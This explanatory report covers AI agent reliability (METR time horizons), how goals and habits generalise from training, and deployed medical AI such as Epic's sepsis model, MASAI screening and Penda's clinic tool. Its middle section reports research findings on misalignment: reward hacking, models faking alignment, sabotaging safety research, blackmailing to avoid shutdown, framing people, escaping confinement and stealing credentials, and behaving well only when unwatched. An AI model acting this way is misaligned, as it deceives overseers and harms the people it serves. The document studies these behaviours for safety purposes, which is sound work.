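METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the agent takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

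METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. An agent that completed one-hour tasks with 50% reliability could complete only 10- to 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability.

A 50% horizon could describe an agent like A or one like B, and METR's data suggest something in between. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

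Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that all repeated runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of METR's cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites a calculation that the horizon at which four runs out of four succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If failures were purely random, an agent would need a success rate of 84% per run to succeed four times in a row half the time, and the horizon for that would be even shorter than the 80% horizon. Many of the failures therefore belong to particular tasks, and an operator could hope to identify some of those tasks in advance.

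### A half-life for agents

High-stakes uses need success rates far above 80%, which METR doesn't measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizons for them. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls by half with each further stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays. That stretch is the 50% horizon, T, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

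success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Solving this for t gives a horizon of T × ln p ÷ ln 0.5 at any success rate p, or about T ÷ 69 at 99%. The last column below applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes |
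| 99.99% | 1/6,931 | 21 seconds |

The model would make sense if a task consisted of many consecutive steps and a mistake in any of them caused the whole task to fail. Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Judged by eye, without a formal test, the curve fitted METR's data for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable parameter. Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), and the ratios for other models were lower still. The curve fitted human results badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4%. People may be better at repairing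 their mistakes, though Ord points out that combining results from people of different ability would also flatten the curve.

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes his 2026 conclusion that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Later analyses had fitted a more flexible curve:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's half-life, and a lower value means failures are concentrated early. Estimates of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

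This means that an agent that survives the first hour becomes more likely to finish, but it also shortens the 99% horizon for a given 50% horizon. With a κ of 0.9, the 99% horizon is about 110 times shorter than the 50% horizon, instead of 69 times, and with a κ of 0.6 it is about 1,160 times shorter. For the agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would then be between 2 and 22 minutes. These figures extend the curves well beyond the range where anyone has checked them, so they mainly show how uncertain the 99% horizon is.

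### Do agents get steadier as they work?

The risk of failure may be constant within each task and only appear to fall with time because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed on about 72% of one-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched this rate would predict about 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 25%, because nearly all its successes at that length would come from the easier half.

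Zhao proves that any horizon curve that seems to show a falling risk of failure could also come from tasks whose risk is constant or rising, so the curve alone cannot show whether the risk falls. Repeated runs provide the missing information. If the risk is constant and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If succeeding twice at the one-hour task is more likely, the differences lie between tasks, and the risk within each task must be rising.

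The published figures for four runs point to a risk of failure that rises during a task, but only if we assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind on two open reasoning models, using artificial tasks in which a program could check each step. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on the first half of the task when it had twice as many steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to read. The assumption can therefore fail, and nobody yet knows how the risk of failure changes as an agent works through a realistic task.

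An operator may not need to know whether steps become harder because they are part of a longer task, since dividing the work into short, separate tasks with a check after each would help either way.

### The figures for November 2026

METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the best model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was under an hour.

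The estimates have also become less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long the tasks take humans. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

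The new tests also included work that calls for judgement, on which the models did much worse. In one test, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning much more easily where a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

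Many high-stakes decisions, such as whether to discharge a patient, cannot be tested automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is just as large for research work inside AI companies. Naam compared the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google reported from their own use with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They were converted from a general index of capability, not measured by METR, so conversion error may account for some of the gap, but it would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

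### Critiques of the measurements

Human working time is a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 99.9% horizon in the table above, 3.5 minutes, falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where shorter tasks are not necessarily safer.

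The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

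The estimate of the 80% horizon is less robust. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Will the 99% horizon follow?

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Under Ord's half-life model, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon, or roughly 22 months later at the current pace. Each doubling would also halve the failure rate on short tasks.

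The Princeton findings give reasons to doubt that models are quickly becoming dependable on everything they can already do. Over two years in which METR's horizons doubled several times, Rabanser and colleagues saw only small gains in overall reliability and persistently low outcome consistency. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because when a model starts to succeed half the time at a task it used to fail, its horizon grows and its consistency falls. But rapid improvement on tasks that models could already do should have raised the Princeton scores more.

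METR's expectation would also be wrong if some errors were unrelated to task length. If an agent misread 2% of requests, however short the task, its 50% and 80% horizons could keep doubling for years, but it would have no 99% horizon because it would never succeed more than 98% of the time. The *Nature* study of 32 models is some evidence for this, since it found hardly any questions so easy that models never got them wrong, though those models are now old.

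Researchers could test whether failures on easy tasks persist from one model to the next by running each model on the same set of tasks and counting its failures. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time. METR says that it would need many more tasks to measure reliability at this level, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had wrong answer keys, a perfect agent would score about 98%.

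## Experiments on which goals and habits carry over from training

Repeated runs and time horizons measure skill. Training also gives a system goals and habits, such as finishing quickly or admitting doubt, which determine how it uses that skill. A system's skill can carry over to new conditions even when its goals do not.

Suppose a hospital trains an agent to shorten the queue in its emergency department, and in every training case the only way to do this is to get patients seen sooner. At a second hospital, the agent can also send patients home. If its skill doesn't carry over, it books doctors who are off duty, and staff notice within the hour. But if it is still skilled and has learned to aim for a short queue, it sends sick people home, writing convincing discharge letters and ordering taxis for them. Each step looks like good work, and running the agent again wouldn't reveal the error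 because it would make the same one each time.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation. They argue that a capable system with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable system can only cause accidents.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin.

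1. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.
2. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably.
3. They then put the coin in random places.
4. The agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin still often touches it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the normally trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. A tester who counted only coins would see a success rate of about 59% and might think the agent had mediocre skill rather than the wrong goal.

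Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out what the agent was pursuing. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so its aim was apparently to move right, not to reach the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, so either colour or shape could have identified the target. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

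More levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward on all of them. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in medical models. But when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The remedy is easy once somebody knows what to vary, but the hospital would have had to realise that its training cases never included the option of sending patients home.

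Unlike language models, these agents couldn't be told their goal in words. But an instruction leaves much unspecified, and a language model fills the gaps with habits from its training.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025, later in *Nature*) found that a language model can learn a broad habit from narrow training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control is the most informative because the effect disappeared when the apparent reason for writing insecure code changed.

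OpenAI researchers repeated the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers in any area made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make quick money.

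To find the cause, Wang and colleagues searched the model's internal activity for patterns that had grown stronger. One pattern, which they associate with toxic characters in text, controlled the behaviour best. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned copies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models and links them to web stories about villains and domination. On this explanation, a model trained to give bad advice without admitting that it's bad becomes more like the kind of character who would do that. The explanation also fits the educational control, because showing insecure code in order to teach doesn't suggest a malicious character.

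*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 training sets and found that susceptibility to the effect varied widely but had no clear relation to model size. Deception increased most consistently. Every model also became less coherent, so the training damaged skill as well as conduct. According to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on insecure code has this effect in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families only on versions specialised for programming.

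A misalignment rate of 4% or 5% is weak evidence that a model has generalised from harmful content in its training data. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned with one data set and 4.5% with another, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that superficial features of the training data may account for part of the effect. The comparison of right and wrong answers to the same questions is much stronger evidence of generalisation from harmful content.

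### Learning to cheat

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident, though none would deliberately train a hospital assistant on 6,000 pieces of bad advice. A model asked to make a program pass tests may cheat, for example, by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they told a model about such cheats, either in the prompt or through artificial documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The tasks came from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and fake agreement with its developers' aims.

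Ordinary safety training then fixed only part of the problem. The model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A hospital that tested such an assistant only in chat would miss the remaining misalignment.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises three countermeasures that worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more diverse, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but this no longer leads to other misconduct. Similarly, training on insecure code did not lead to wider misconduct when the code was presented as educational.

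Two teams have tried to reproduce this with open models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so passing them required cheating. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never cheated. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, got less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute. One small Olmo model framed a colleague in up to 65% of runs of one test, but GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and otherwise changed little. Jose and Stastny note that the institute's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model misaligned in other ways, but it's not yet possible to predict which models will be affected.

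Inoculation also has to happen while the model is learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried inoculating a model beforehand with about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been given the documents. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of a habit is a poor guide to how the habit will spread.

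Even a successful countermeasure may only hide the misalignment. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% under ordinary conditions, but certain prompts raised the rate to 13%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt. Mixing harmless data into the training set, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, can leave similar triggers. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but such triggers may remain, so a developer who repairs a model this way should also test it on prompts that resemble the original bad data.

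### Good conduct that carries over

The same breadth can be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on good conduct to an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning. This added training used realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. A comparison model was trained from the same starting point with equal computing, but without this data.

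The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. In one variant, the extra conversations were all about health, but the model's conduct also improved in other fields. Another variant excluded health and science, and the model's answers about health still improved by doctors' criteria. A hospital could therefore benefit from safety training that didn't cover health.

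Good conduct was also fairly hard to remove. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the model trained on good conduct became somewhat worse at health questions but kept much more of its good conduct elsewhere than the comparison model did. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference.

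Good conduct carries over less easily from chat to work as an agent. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models for safety almost entirely on chat. When tested as agents in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which left the models to fall back on patterns from pre-training, such as science fiction about AI. As part of the remedy, the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to the chat training. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct as an agent improved faster.

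### Teaching the reasons for rules

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of training for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose to commit blackmail, commit sabotage or frame someone for a crime in scenarios that tempted it to do so. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
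| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row has the most impressive result. In that training, the model only advised users who faced a dilemma, yet its own conduct as an agent improved as much as it did with 28 times as much training on situations like the test.

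It is less clear whether the reasons caused the difference. To produce the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, but rewriting could improve an answer in many ways besides its reasoning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. They gave two copies of a small Llama model documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the second's by American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations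 fitted either aim, as the coin levels did, so the documents determined which one the model learned.

Li and colleagues used the same method to discourage harmful acts by agents facing replacement. Training on documents explaining the rules, then on example conversations, reduced the rate of such acts from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning alone reduced it only to 48% and 14%. The documents dealt specifically with self-preservation, so the experiment did not test the method on an unforeseen kind of misconduct.

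Another experiment compared explanations with extra rules. The first Qwen model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases when trained on bare rules. More detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explanations of the same length lowered it to 2%. Explaining rules might also help organisations that write instructions for an assistant, although these models learned the explanations in training instead of reading them in a prompt.

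### When later training rewards the opposite

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small share of training examples can undo much of what a model learned from documents. One model learned a charter of fairness rules from documents, then trained on 8,192 examples of choosing ships for trading runs, in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

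In CoinRun, 2% of the levels substantially corrected the aim, and in this experiment 2% of the examples reversed it. The other 98% fitted either aim in both cases, so the few that distinguished between them had a disproportionate effect. Developers should therefore check most carefully for errors in training cases where doing the right thing requires giving something up. Asking the model won't reveal these errors, because both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation.

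Rules that models only read about carried over weakly. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the training examples. Documents describing the rules raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

Reinforcement learning can also reward breaking a rule directly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this training, it answered 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy that had not learned the rules. By the end, the two answered about the same share. Before 92% of the taught model's harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for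 the other copy.

Giving reasons for the rules made little difference in this experiment. But the main reason given was a peculiar one, that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A better reason might have made more difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their teaching lasted through reinforcement learning, but there the rewards favoured harmless conduct. They don't claim that their teaching would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

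### From small experiments to production models

Most of these experiments used small models, artificial data or both. They are good at identifying causes, because researchers can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect. They are much worse at predicting how often a behaviour will occur in a commercial model, which learns from far more varied data. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment depended on the fraction of wrong answers in the training data. When people had written the data, misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

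Results can also disappear at a larger scale. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on extra documents about well-behaved AI, which cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on the same kind of documents. The benefit mostly faded after reasoning training, and on agent tests the model did no better than one trained without them. OpenAI added the documents after pre-training and left out safety training, so this result doesn't rule out other versions of the method.

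In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the closest experiment to real production, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus on 80 production tasks that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its confinement, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. Before this training, the model never did so. The researchers deliberately kept the flawed tasks, so the result shows what unchecked cheating can lead to but doesn't measure how common it is in released models.

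This model misbehaved when doing so could earn a high score and appeared aligned when nothing was obviously grading it. The small experiments correctly suggested that cheating could spread, but it spread in a narrower form that was harder to detect than they had suggested. The researchers had based some of their simulations on real incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved in similar ways. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misalignment that severe from its checks before release.

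Success on known tests is limited evidence for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later described four other kinds of failure in leading companies' models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

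Anthropic has since added a test that can't be completed within the rules, to see whether a model will break them. A hospital could run a similar test before it lets an agent process referrals. It could give the agent 50 referrals, five of them missing a doctor's signature, and check whether the agent reports those five or forges the signatures.

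## Deployed systems measured in hospitals and on roads

A test with planted referrals can show how an agent handles a temptation the test's designers thought of, but records of real use also include unforeseen cases. The best such records for AI systems come from hospitals and roads, because doctors and police were counting deaths, injuries and missed diagnoses before the systems came into use.

### A sepsis alarm that did worse than advertised

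Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released one such model in 2018. It was a narrow system, a formula with fixed weights that turned data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

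In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without, of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases.

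Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects to its use of billing codes to identify sepsis. These codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill, which a warning system has to get right.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion. The skin-cancer model that relied on doctors' ink marks had the same defect.

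Hospitals also differ in their patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's discrimination ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The Michigan result therefore reflects a distribution shift as well as a badly chosen target, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

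### What local retraining changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the changes: a more flexible type of model, a clinical definition of sepsis, and training on each hospital's own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with discrimination of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 was about right this time.

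Most of the alarms are still false. If a hospital sets the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged have sepsis, depending on the site. At Michigan, where that percentage is the lowest of the four sites, catching 60 cases means flagging about 460 patients, 400 of whom don't have sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts.

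The study leaves out some of the hardest patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Alerts may also have inflated the results, because they prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relies on those orders. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

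All four sites had retrained the model on local data, so the study can't show how version 2 performs without it. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### A narrow system that passed a trial

Accuracy alone does not guarantee better outcomes, which a randomised trial can measure directly. The largest such trial of medical AI so far is MASAI, in Sweden's breast screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with a commercial AI system.

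The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans (The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*).

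The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 without (93 women). The difference is too small to prove that AI reduced interval cancers, but the trial did show that AI didn't noticeably increase them, which was its aim.

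Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The extra detections are harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the rest, and others might never have harmed the woman. Large interval cancers fell by 21% and aggressive ones by 27%, which suggests that at least some of the early detections mattered.

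The MASAI system had several advantages over Epic's first model. Mammograms are standardised images, a biopsy settles whether a woman has cancer, and a radiologist still read every scan. The AI was mainly used to choose which scans a second radiologist should read. A cancer therefore went undetected only if both the AI and a radiologist missed it, though a low AI score could have made the only radiologist reading the scan less careful.

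A narrow AI system reduced deaths in one trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the trial of 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them. That is about one fewer death per 140 patients, and most of the reduction was among patients the software had marked as high-risk.

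### A general model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, wanted a tool that could provide comments on almost any medical complaint, unlike mammography software, which analyses only breast images. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of Penda's patients.

Penda first tried fixed rules, adding decision trees for some common conditions to its record software in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, these and other improvements raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered few of the situations that officers face, so in 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the notes from a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. Penda adapted the model only by describing its clinics and Kenyan guidelines in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

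At first, officers had to press a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines. Some of the errors, however, arose because officers were using the model somewhere unlike the places that supplied most of its training text. It treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is ordinary at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision".

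The reviewers considered 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and in 67 of those cases the officer put at least some of the bad advice into the final notes. In 118 other consultations, the response helped the officer remove a risk from the original notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

Penda's own team had earlier audited 100 responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of a random sample of 100 containing none would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore almost certainly applied different standards, and a hospital that relied only on its own audit could easily have judged the tool safer than outside reviewers would.

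### Fewer errors on paper

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. The new version reads the notes as the officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but need not follow.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of this version over almost 40,000 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

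Those figures imply that raters found a meaningful treatment error in roughly 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. Among visits that ended with a green light for treatment, 34% contained a treatment error, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. Supervisors can use the lights to decide which visits to review first, but they would miss many errors if they skipped the visits with green lights.

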